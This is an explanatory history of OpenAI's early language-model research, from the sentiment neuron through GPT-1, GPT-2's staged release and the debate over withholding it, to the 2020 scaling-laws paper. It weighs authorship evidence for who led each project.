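# Who led OpenAI's early pretraining work, from GPT-1 to GPT-3 (2018–2020)

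## Alec Radford and the making of GPT-1 and GPT-2, 2017 to February 2019

OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, built GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 between 2018 and 2020. They are language models, programs that predict and write text, and OpenAI later developed this line of models into ChatGPT. Over those two years its largest language model grew from 117 million parameters, the usual measure of size, to 175 billion. Alec Radford was first author of the papers on GPT-1 and GPT-2. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led a study of how such models improve with scale. Dario Amodei directed the work on GPT-3, and Tom Brown was first author of its paper.

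### Language models and how they learn

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, which is a word or a piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Given "The capital of France is", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris" and the rest to other tokens. To write text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

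The network computes its predictions from its parameters, adjustable numbers that start out random. During training, a program compares each prediction with the token that came next and shifts every parameter slightly to make that token more likely. The error is measured by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, averaged over a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and is easier to picture. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both, and researchers measure both on held-out text, which the model did not see in training.

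Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. It needs no labels, because the right answer at every position is already in the text. Fine-tuning follows, using labelled examples of one task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Because labelling takes human labour and raw text is nearly free, a method that learns mostly from raw text is appealing.

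All the GPT models use the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Its central operation, attention, lets the network draw directly on any earlier token in its window when it makes a prediction. The usual design before it was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text step by step and carries everything it retains in one running state, so words from far back tend to fade.

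### How papers record credit

In machine learning, the first author of a paper has usually done most of the work, and the last is often the senior researcher who supervised it. An asterisk can mark authors who contributed equally, and the corresponding author is the one readers should contact. Some papers, mostly those with many authors, include a statement of who did what. This is the best evidence, since it is specific and all the co-authors have seen it. Author order is weaker evidence because teams apply the conventions unevenly, and a list of names doesn't show who had the idea or who persuaded others to provide the computing time.

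A job title is another kind of evidence, showing who was responsible for a group's work. The podcast Clearer Thinking described Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, as leading the company's research and as "one of the architects behind the GPT models". That may well be right, but it doesn't establish what he did on any particular model.

### The sentiment unit

Radford came to OpenAI from Indico, a machine-learning start-up. According to Pressman (2023), in *How a couple of Olin College students helped spark the AI chatbot*, he had left Olin College, a small engineering school near Boston, to build the company with fellow students. At Indico, he and Luke Metz were the primary authors on DCGAN, a network that learned to produce images from unlabelled ones. Pearce, in *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 1*, traces everything that followed to that 2015 work's idea of training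 a model to generate data, which needs no labels, and then reusing what it has learned on tasks where labels are scarce.

Radford moved to OpenAI in 2016. In an interview that year with his old high school's magazine, which Pressman quotes, he called the job "a role kind of similar to joining a graduate program". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, gave a similar account in a March 2023 talk, reported by Yao (2023) in *The Story Behind ChatGPT*. He said Radford was excited about language and was working on chatbots, and "we were very supportive of him to do whatever he wanted" while the others pursued "serious projects". Brockman said he and Sutskever were running OpenAI at the time, so his account is first-hand, but he gave it after ChatGPT's success, which may have influenced how he told it.

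In April 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever reported in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* that they had trained an LSTM network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which were favourable. The network read one byte (roughly one character) at a time and predicted the next. It had a single layer of 4,096 units, each holding a number that changed as the network read. Training took about a month on four graphics processors.

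The three researchers then fed the trained network sentences from film reviews, recorded the values of its units at the end of each sentence, and used labelled examples to fit a linear classifier to those values. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard test, the classifier got 91.8% of sentences right. The previous best, a combination of 30 models, had reached 90.2%. The classifier was fitted with a penalty that discouraged it from using many inputs, and it needed surprisingly few. Looking into why, the researchers found one unit that tracked sentiment almost by itself. A cut-off on that unit's value classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. When the researchers fixed the unit's value at positive or negative, the model wrote reviews of the matching kind, though some of the negative ones still contained a favourable sentence.

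The method had clear limits. On Yelp reviews, which concern businesses rather than products, accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled examples increased ten-thousandfold, and it ended just below that of a simple method based on counting word sequences. The model also did badly on a test built from descriptions of images. Radford and colleagues attributed much of this to the narrowness of the training text. *Interpretability and Feature Representations*, a later re-examination of the sentiment neuron, calls for caution in reading meaning into any single neuron. That criticism applies more to the sentiment neuron than to the lesson OpenAI drew about prediction as a way of learning.

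OpenAI drew that lesson at once. In the blog post *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the team wrote that they "were very surprised" and that they believed the effect to be a general property of certain large networks trained to predict the next step of their input. In 2023 Brockman described the result as the moment when it became clear that a model could get from syntax to meaning, and he started the story there again in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Greg Brockman traces OpenAI's journey from GPT-1 to GPT-5* (2025). These accounts count as only one source because both are Brockman's, but the 2017 post supports their substance.

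### GPT-1

OpenAI announced the model now called GPT-1 in a post dated 11 June 2018, *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning*. Radford, Narasimhan and two colleagues described the model in a paper, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. Pretraining a language model and then fine-tuning it was not new, and the four researchers cited earlier work by Dai and Le and by Howard and Ruder as the closest to their own. Those teams had used LSTMs, mainly to classify texts. Radford and his colleagues used a Transformer instead and applied it to a much wider range of tasks.

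Pretraining maximises the quantity

L1(U) = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here U is the training text, uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the model can see, and Θ is the set of parameters. The formula is the sum, over the whole text, of the log-probability the model gave to each actual next token. Apart from the sign and the averaging, this is the loss described above.

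The network was a 12-layer Transformer decoder, in which each position has access only to what comes before it. It represented each token as a list of 768 numbers and processed 512 tokens at a time. It was trained on 100 passes through BooksCorpus, more than 7,000 unpublished books, many of them adventure, fantasy and romance. Radford and colleagues chose books because their long stretches of continuous text let a model learn to use distant context. The One Billion Word Benchmark, a dataset of about the same size, had its sentences shuffled, which removes the long-range context. After training, the model's perplexity on the books was 18.4.

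Fine-tuning adds one small layer on top. The model reads a labelled example, the new layer takes the 768 numbers that the network has computed at the last token, and it turns them into a probability for each possible label. Training now maximises L2, the log-probability of the correct labels. The team kept the original objective running alongside it:

L3 = L2 + λL1

with λ set to 0.5. The model thus learned the task while it went on practising prediction on the task's own text, at half weight. Three passes through the labelled data were enough in most cases.

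Many tasks have inputs that aren't a single run of text, and earlier systems used a special network for each task. GPT-1 instead rearranged the input into one sequence. In textual entailment, for example, the model must decide whether a hypothesis, such as "Someone is making music", follows from a premise, such as "A woman is playing the cello on a stage". The program joins a start marker, the premise, a delimiter, the hypothesis and an end marker, and the network reads the sequence like any other text. The new layer then gives probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral. If these are 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15, and the correct label is entailment, the example adds log 0.8, or about −0.22, to L2, and training pushes that figure towards zero. With three labels, the new layer has only 768 × 3 = 2,304 weights. All the other weights except the embeddings of the added markers come from pretraining.

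For multiple-choice questions, the program builds one sequence per candidate answer and compares their scores. To judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, it processes them in both orders, since order should not matter, and adds the results.

GPT-1 set new records on 9 of the 12 datasets the team tried. The table shows some of the results, along with the combined score on GLUE, a suite of language tasks.

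| Test | Task | Previous best | GPT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story Cloze | Choose the right ending for a short story | 77.6 | 86.5 |
| RACE | Answer questions from school English exams | 53.3 | 59.0 |
| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is grammatical | 35.0 | 45.4 |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, in many kinds of text | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| GLUE | Combined score | 68.9 | 72.8 |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film-review sentences | 93.2 | 91.3 |
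| RTE | Entailment, with 2,490 examples | 61.7 | 56.0 |

GPT-1's clearest failure was on RTE, where it lost to a system trained on several tasks at once. Radford and colleagues guessed that GPT-1 would also benefit from multi-task training, which they had not tried. On SST-2, it lost to a byte-level LSTM that Radford had helped build in 2017.

The most informative experiments removed or replaced one part of the system at a time. Removing pretraining lowered the average score over eight tasks from 74.7 to 59.9, while replacing the Transformer with an LSTM lowered it to 69.1. Pretraining therefore contributed most to the score, though the new architecture also contributed substantially. The extra term in L3 was part of the method, but removing it raised the average slightly, to 75.0. The team interpreted the results to mean that the term helps on large datasets but not on small ones. That fits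 most of the figures, though RTE is small and gained from the term.

The team also tested what the pretrained model could do without fine-tuning. To classify a film review, for instance, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability of coming next. Scores on such tests rose steadily during pretraining. The stated purpose was to understand why pretraining helps. Pearce, in *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 2*, sees these tests as the first sign that people could use the model directly, by giving it the right text to continue, and describes the discovery as gradual and somewhat accidental.

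### GPT-2

GPT-2 made that side experiment the main subject. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, and at first withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Radford, Wu and colleagues described the work in a technical paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" describes learning a single task as estimating p(output | input), the probability of an output given an input. A system that does many tasks has to estimate p(output | input, task), and earlier designs often built the task into the network or the training procedure. With language, it is simpler to state the task in the text itself. For example, an instruction to translate into French, an English sentence and its French version can form one sequence of tokens.

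When a model learns to predict such sequences from beginning to end, its loss covers every token, including those of the French version. Supervised training would count only the French tokens, but the objective on those tokens is the same. A model that predicted the whole sequence as well as possible would therefore also translate as well as possible, without anyone marking which part is the answer. Training a model to that point is difficult. In preliminary experiments on this simplified version of the problem, Radford and colleagues found that large enough models did learn several tasks, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

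Real text is less tidy, but it contains many accidental examples of tasks. The team found web pages that quote a French phrase and then translate it into English, or remark that "perfume" sounds better as "parfum". They bet that a big enough model would learn tasks from such passages because doing so would help it predict the text.

The team needed varied text, but existing scrapes of the whole web contained a lot of gibberish, so they relied on users of Reddit, a discussion site, to filter pages. They collected every outbound link that had earned at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of approval. After removing duplicates and cleaning the text, they had a little over 8 million documents from 45 million links, totaling 40 GB, which they named WebText. They left out Wikipedia because many tests draw on it.

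The design hardly changed, though the model could now read 1,024 tokens at a time, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and normalised its internal values at a different point in each layer. The main change was size. The team trained four models, the smallest equivalent to GPT-1, and named the largest GPT-2. The table shows the four models' perplexity on two tests that they were not trained on.

| Parameters | Layers | LAMBADA | One Billion Word |
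|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 12 | 35.1 | 75.2 |
| 345 million | 24 | 15.6 | 55.7 |
| 762 million | 36 | 10.9 | 44.6 |
| 1,542 million | 48 | 8.6 | 42.2 |
| Previous best | | 99.8 | 21.8 |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage that people can complete only if they have read at least 50 tokens of context. GPT-2 reduced the perplexity from 99.8 to 8.6. It beat the previous best on 7 of 8 language-modelling datasets, even though most of the competing systems had trained on the data in question. The exception was One Billion Word, where it fell far short of the record. That benchmark's sentences are shuffled, so long context doesn't help, and it is also the largest of the eight, which gives specialised systems plenty of data to learn from.

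On other tasks the results were mixed, and the team reported them candidly:

- On CoQA, a set of conversations about a document, GPT-2 scored 55 F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answers. That matched or beat 3 of 4 baseline systems, which had learned from more than 127,000 labelled examples. People score 89, and the best trained system was close to that. Some of GPT-2's answers came from crude rules, such as replying to a "who" question with a name from the document.
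- Adding "TL;DR:" after a news article made the model write something like a summary. By the standard measure it barely beat three sentences picked at random.
- It translated French into English at 11.5 BLEU, a score for similarity to human translations, where the best system trained without paired translations had 33.5. Even so, the team had tried to remove non-English pages, and only about 10 MB of French had slipped through.
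- It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly; the smallest model did not get past 1%. In a footnote Radford appears as the human comparison, with 14 right out of 100 and a plea for three more.

The researchers judged zero-shot performance, meaning performance with no task-specific training, to be "still far from use-able". More importantly, nearly every score improved with model size, and even the largest model underfitted WebText. Its perplexity was still falling when training stopped, and was about as high on the training text as on held-out text, whereas a model that had mainly memorised its data would have done much better on the training text. These results made it reasonable to expect more from a bigger model, a question that Kaplan and McCandlish studied systematically the following year.

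### What the author lists show

The GPT-1 paper has four authors, in order, Radford, Karthik Narasimhan, Tim Salimans and Sutskever. It has no equal-contribution marks or contribution statement, but by the usual conventions, the author order suggests that Radford was the main contributor and Sutskever the senior one. Amodei is not an author, which is strong evidence that he didn't lead the research on GPT-1. It is weaker evidence that he didn't manage the project, since a research head can give a project people and hardware without signing the paper.

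The GPT-2 author list is longer and more carefully marked. Radford and Jeffrey Wu come first, each with one asterisk, as equal contributors. Rewon Child and David Luan come next, without marks. Amodei and Sutskever are last, with two asterisks each, as a second equal pair. Radford and Wu probably shared the main work, and Amodei and Sutskever the senior role. The marks don't show that Amodei contributed as much as Radford, or whether he set the direction, found the computing power or worked on the experiments. Radford is the corresponding author, as he was in 2017.

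Accounts of this period tend to leave Wu out. Pressman's profile correctly calls Radford the lead author of the 2018 paper and never mentions Wu, which is reasonable in an article about Olin College. The Wall Street Journal's podcast series on OpenAI, according to Podchaser's transcript, describes "Radford and a small team" working on the Amazon reviews, then covers GPT-1 and GPT-2 without naming a second researcher. The GPT-2 paper is a better source for that model, and it gives Wu and Radford equal credit.

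Blog credits are even less precise. OpenAI's post on the sentiment unit lists five authors, the three from the paper plus Brockman and Jack Clark, with no indication of who did the research and who helped write it up.

Radford is first author of all three papers from 2017 to 2019. Sutskever is the only other person credited on all three, and he is always listed last. Pearce treats the papers as a single line of thought, and each does build on the ideas in the one before. But he chose them because Radford wrote them, so his account can't show how much colleagues contributed. The author lists and Brockman's testimony are better evidence of that, and both indicate that Radford led the hands-on research for GPT-1 and shared that lead with Wu for GPT-2. Sutskever probably had a senior role in both, though no document from the time describes it explicitly. Amodei's name first appears with GPT-2.

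## The staged release of GPT-2 and the dispute over misuse

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it published the paper but released only the smallest of the four versions of the model, with some code for generating text. It withheld the three larger versions, the WebText dataset and the training code. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, no major research group was previously known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons.

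### What OpenAI said in February

In the announcement, OpenAI listed four malicious uses it could imagine: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). It said it was withholding the full model because of concerns about "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale".

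In the post, OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear. OpenAI acknowledged that other groups could reproduce the model, but argued that withholding it would limit who did so first and give researchers time to discuss the implications of such models. It promised to revisit the subject in six months.

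The press was less tentative. Wired's headline was "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and a Guardian columnist told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, later called the "too dangerous" headline overwrought. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* recounts that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo, in an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing models in general. OpenAI's representatives said afterwards that they weren't certain GPT-2 was safe, but had never meant to present it as known to be dangerous. The Next Web blamed both OpenAI and the headline writers for the confusion, which seems fair. In 2026 The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still misattributed the phrase "too dangerous" to OpenAI as a direct quotation.

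### Who stood behind the decision

Seven people signed the February post: Radford, Wu, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Miles Brundage and Sutskever. Dario Amodei was then OpenAI's research director and Clark its policy director. Clark did most of the arguing in public, and in June he testified to the US Congress about synthetic media. Brundage and Amanda Askell, who worked on policy research, defended the decision in a panel discussion with its critics. Their colleague Irene Solaiman was first author of OpenAI's final report on the release, published in November.

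None of these documents records who made the decision. As a research director who signed the announcement, Amodei presumably agreed with the decision and may well have pressed for it. But he is not an author of the May update or the November report, while Radford and Wu are authors of both. The policy team did most of the follow-up work, with help from the researchers who had built the model.

### From one small model to all four

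OpenAI released the models over nine months, in order of size.

| Date (2019) | Parameters | Figure in the GPT-2 paper | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 117 million | The paper and sampling code |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Access to the two larger models for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | A six-month report |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1,542 million | The final report |

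The two sets of figures describe the same models. OpenAI miscounted the parameters at first and later corrected the figures. The smallest model's design gives roughly 124 million parameters: 38.6 million for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens at 768 numbers each, 0.8 million for the 1,024 positions, and 85.1 million for 12 layers of about 7.1 million each. Using GPT-1's smaller vocabulary of about 40,500 tokens instead gives all four of the paper's figures, so that substitution probably caused the miscount, though OpenAI described it only as an error.

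OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in its May update, defining it as the gradual release of a family of models, with time between steps to study their properties and effects. The February post contains neither the term nor any commitment to publish the larger models, though accounts of the episode often treat staged release as the plan from the start. MIT Technology Review reported in August that OpenAI had "revised its stance" in May. Part of the idea dated from at least February, when Askell and Brundage mentioned that OpenAI was considering access for vetted researchers, but readers then had no reason to expect the full model by November.

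In May, OpenAI also explained what it had weighed in choosing the next size to release, including how easily people could get coherent text from each model, how soon others would build an equivalent, and whether anyone was already misusing the smaller one. It judged that many groups could by then train a model as capable as the 345-million-parameter version, so withholding it would achieve little.

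### The case against withholding

Many researchers thought the announcement was publicity. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI’s controversial model is a potential threat to society* reported that François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library, called it a fear-mongering stunt. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked on Twitter that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had tried the large model before the announcement but no researcher he knew of had.

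Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, made the complaint in more detail in an essay that Zeus News reproduced. He accepted that machine-written text posed some risk, and wrote that he had thought so since 2015, when he trained networks to fake product reviews. He objected that GPT-2 was good but ordinary work that any of dozens of laboratories might produce within a month or two. He argued that withholding it made sense only if OpenAI's technology was special. Clark replied to such critics that OpenAI wanted this conversation. He wrote that nobody had settled how to assess the risk of a system whose abilities emerge only in testing, or who should assess it.

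That reply didn't address the complaint about evidence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, pointed out that OpenAI had published a bulleted list of risks but nothing like a rigorous assessment, while denying outside researchers the model they would need to make one. OpenAI partly conceded the point in May, when it gave partners the two larger models and published about 250,000 text samples from each model at each setting so that others could work on detecting generated text.

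Others worried about open science. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, told The Verge that well-funded laboratories put academics "at a big disadvantage" when they don't share (carried in The Lowdown Blog, *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing*, 2019). On Twitter she called the decision "Malicious BS". She also thought it futile, because the paper and post gave a determined group most of what it needed. The decision would instead shut out the students and researchers with the least computing power. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, later credited OpenAI's partnerships with reducing this problem, though selected partners are a small part of the research community.

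Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, made a broader argument in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an essay for the online magazine The Gradient. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. He argued that deception loses much of its power once people know it is possible, whereas knowing that nuclear weapons exist protects nobody from fallout. Stalin could erase enemies from photographs because few viewers knew that photographs could be altered, but Photoshop is now everywhere and does limited harm. Zhang therefore wanted the model published, if need be after a short delay with a fixed end date. He also argued that GPT-2's writing was too incoherent to be directly useful to a malicious actor. Radford then told him that he had linked to the wrong set of samples, and Zhang added a correction saying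 that the unselected samples were much closer in quality to the ones OpenAI had showcased.

### The case for caution

*OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply also published in The Gradient, disputed the comparison with Photoshop. It argued that fake material had never been so easy to generate, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Doctoring a photograph takes a person some time, while a language model can generate thousands of different comments by itself. Public awareness also helps less with fake comments, because readers who know they exist still can't tell which ones are fake and may start to distrust the real ones.

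Much of the dispute was about an analogy with computer security. OpenAI had called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw privately and publishing it once a fix exists. EFF found the analogy useless because no company could issue a fix for fake news and OpenAI had set no date for publication. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same difference in *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They argued that defenders can fix a published software flaw quickly, but society adapts to convincing fake text much more slowly, so the security benefits of openness are "likely weaker within AI". Both arguments have merit, but they differ on whether a few months' delay would get society any closer to a defence, and nobody had evidence on that in early 2019.

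OpenAI's decision probably had more supporters than the headlines suggested. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong post, noted that news coverage and Twitter select for anger. Jeremy Howard set out a case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), but even he wrote that he was not ready to say whether OpenAI should have released the model.

### Two students' copies

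Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, soon tested the claim that others could easily reproduce GPT-2. In June 2019 he announced that he had trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and intended to publish it. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, mainly because he thought someone would eventually build a model that really was dangerous, and researchers would then need an established norm of stopping to think. In *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* he conceded that his copy was weaker than the original and that releasing it would have had less effect. He still held it back, partly because publishing it would have undermined his message.

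In August, days after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, published a copy of the full-sized one. Their model, OpenGPT-2, scored close to the original on standard tests and took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing to make. They argued that publishing it was a reasonable step towards countering abuse, because others could make the same copy and large language models were the best tools for detecting generated text.

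Matching GPT-2's parameter count was not enough to match its performance, as Leahy's weaker copy shows, but two people with modest funds, Gokaslan and Cohen, built a comparable model within six months. Their model had been public for more than two months when OpenAI released its own largest one. Some larger groups temporarily followed OpenAI's example. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced GROVER, a similar model, without releasing its large versions, and the company Hugging Face held back a large model of its own.

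### The evidence OpenAI collected

OpenAI's November report was an attempt to supply the evidence that critics had missed in February. For signs of misuse, the policy team monitored online forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate groups. It sorted possible abusers into three tiers:

- people with little skill or money, acting from ideology or curiosity;
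- people with moderate programming skills, able to build a product such as a spam tool;
- well-funded, highly skilled groups with long-term aims, such as those that states sponsor.

The team found people discussing misuse on public forums but no direct evidence of misuse itself. Most of these people seemed to understand little about machine learning, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. These findings are reasonable evidence about the first tier and some evidence about the second. They are almost no evidence about the third, as the report acknowledged, because a competent intelligence service doesn't discuss its methods on public forums.

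Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain studied whether readers believed text written by GPT-2. In an early experiment, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A later survey compared model sizes on a ten-point credibility scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small gain over the 774-million model, which was already public, as a reason to release the full model. The figures also suggest that most of the added persuasiveness had already been released with the 774-million model in August.

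A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist Islamist and anarchist texts. The resulting models generated propaganda consistent with each ideology. The experiment showed that a motivated group could use GPT-2 this way, but not that any group had done so.

Detection got harder as models grew. A simple classifier that looked only at which words and word pairs a text contained was right 88% of the time on unrestricted output from the smallest model and 74% on output from the largest. OpenAI's best detector, a fine-tuned version of Facebook's RoBERTa language model, reached about 95% on the largest model, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. If 10,000 of a million posts were machine-written, a detector that erred 5% of the time in both directions would catch 9,500 of them but also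 flag 49,500 genuine posts, so about five of every six flagged posts would be genuine.

### The decision in hindsight

When Clark (2024) reviewed the episode in *Import AI 375*, he had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, a rival AI company. He concluded that every misuse on the February list had come about, but mostly with much better models and much later than he had expected. He thought the most disruptive use so far was cheap, low-quality content written to earn money online, which OpenAI had not listed. He also accepted the critics' complaint about evidence. OpenAI had tested how readers responded to fake news articles, but it had run no experiments to support its warning about impersonation.

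Clark also suspected that withholding the model had led more people to copy it because they wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. That fits OpenGPT-2 better than GROVER, whose makers were studying detection. His point about cost is better supported. He estimated that training GPT-2 cost up to $100,000 in 2019 and a few hundred dollars in 2024. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) put the later figure at about $20. On either estimate, no laboratory could have kept the capability scarce for long.

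The argument returned in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release for fear that it would be used for hacking. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had signed the GPT-2 post with Clark, were also among Anthropic's founders. Through *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them.

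Anthropic's evidence was much stronger than OpenAI's had been in 2019, when OpenAI offered hand-picked writing samples and a list of imagined harms. Anthropic reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities in real software and compared Mythos Preview directly with its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Given flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had produced working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Outsiders could check some of Anthropic's claims. The programmer Simon Willison traced one finding, a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, to a repair dated 25 March 2026 in code that was about 27 years old. The delay also had a clearer purpose than in 2019, because maintainers can fix software flaws. The analogy with responsible disclosure, which EFF had rejected for fake news, therefore fitted much better.

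Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, granted that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he expected the restriction on Mythos to prove justified. He cited maintainers of Linux and of the widely used program curl, who had seen AI-written bug reports go from mostly worthless to mostly real within months. The maintainers were describing AI tools in general, so their accounts are better evidence of this trend than of any claim about Mythos.

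On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, and Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company was relying on new guardrails, which block Fable 5's responses in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity and pass most such requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares just over a week earlier.

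In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, pointed to the names on the 2019 post and accused the same people of repeating the same routine for seven years: "scare, hype, release". He is right about the names and about the financial incentive, which was far larger in 2026. The sequence of events supports his charge less well. Anthropic had written in April that it planned to offer such models widely once it had better safeguards, and in June it released one with safeguards added. OpenAI had made no such promise in February 2019, and it eventually published GPT-2 with no restrictions built in.

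## Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and the scaling laws paper

Nearly all of GPT-2's scores rose with model size, but four models were too few to show how far the trend would continue or how much compute it would take to follow it. In January 2020, two months after OpenAI released the full GPT-2, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which gave formulas for both.

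### The two leaders and their co-authors

Kaplan and McCandlish both came from theoretical physics. Kaplan had spent 15 years in the field as an academic, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD*, and the paper lists him under both Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI. Lessie's *Co-Founder and Chief Science Officer / Anthropic* describes him as a research consultant at OpenAI for two years from January 2019. This profile is automatically generated and therefore weak evidence, but it fits the double affiliation. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei were already working together in 2018, when they wrote a paper on training with large batches of data.

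The paper lists OpenAI as McCandlish's only affiliation. His doctoral research at Stanford dealt partly with quantum gravity. His page on The Org, a company-directory site, describes him as a research lead who built a team to study "the science and scaling of ML". No better source for his title has turned up, but his published work matches the description.

Unlike the GPT-1 and GPT-2 papers, the scaling laws paper states who did what. Kaplan and McCandlish, marked as equal contributors, "led the research". Tom Henighan contributed the LSTM experiments. Tom Brown, Rewon Child, Scott Gray and Radford developed an optimised version of the Transformer code, and Wu, Benjamin Chess and Radford developed the text datasets. Amodei, the last author, "provided guidance throughout the project".

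The statement is strong evidence that Kaplan and McCandlish led the study, and it puts Radford and Wu, who are listed first on the GPT-2 paper, in supporting roles. Amodei's role is less clear. "Guidance" suggests that he supervised, but he could have proposed the whole study or mainly commented on it. Sutskever is not an author, though the acknowledgements thank him, among others, for discussions and feedback.

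### Earlier work on scaling

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, had looked for similar regularities before. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) measured how error falls as training data grows in vision, language and speech. It found power laws throughout, meaning that each time the data grew by a given factor, the error shrank by a fixed factor. Rosenfeld and colleagues objected in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) that such results did not let anyone predict the error of a particular model, and fitted a formula that covered model size and data size together.

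Kaplan and colleagues cited both papers and noted that Rosenfeld's had appeared after they completed their own work. Rosenfeld's paper dates from September 2019, so most of OpenAI's study was probably complete by then, while the staged release of GPT-2 was still under way. The OpenAI team found that data could grow more slowly than the model, whereas Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had found that it needs to grow faster. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, credits Baidu and OpenAI together with quantifying the idea that "bigger is better". OpenAI's main addition was a rule for dividing a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more text.

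### What the team measured

The team trained Transformers on WebText2, an enlarged version of GPT-2's Reddit-filtered dataset. WebText2 contained 20.3 million documents and about 23 billion tokens, and the team set aside 660 million of those tokens for testing. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training sets ranged from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion.

These model sizes leave out the embedding parameters, the tables that turn each token and each position into a list of numbers. Embeddings make up about a third of the parameters in the smallest GPT-2. Kaplan and colleagues excluded them because the trends were cleaner without them, but this later turned out to have distorted one of their main results.

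Most runs took 250,000 steps. Each step adjusted all the parameters once, using a batch of about 524,000 tokens. The team also varied the batch size, context length and network shape, and tested the models on books, Wikipedia and general web pages. Loss on these texts was slightly higher than on WebText2 but fell in parallel with it, so the trends held beyond pages that Reddit users liked.

### Three power laws

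The team fitted a separate formula for each factor that can limit a model's performance. One of these factors is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is measured here in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

| Limiting factor | Loss | Effect of doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | Loss × 0.95 |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | Loss × 0.94 |
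| Compute, C | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | Loss × 0.97 |

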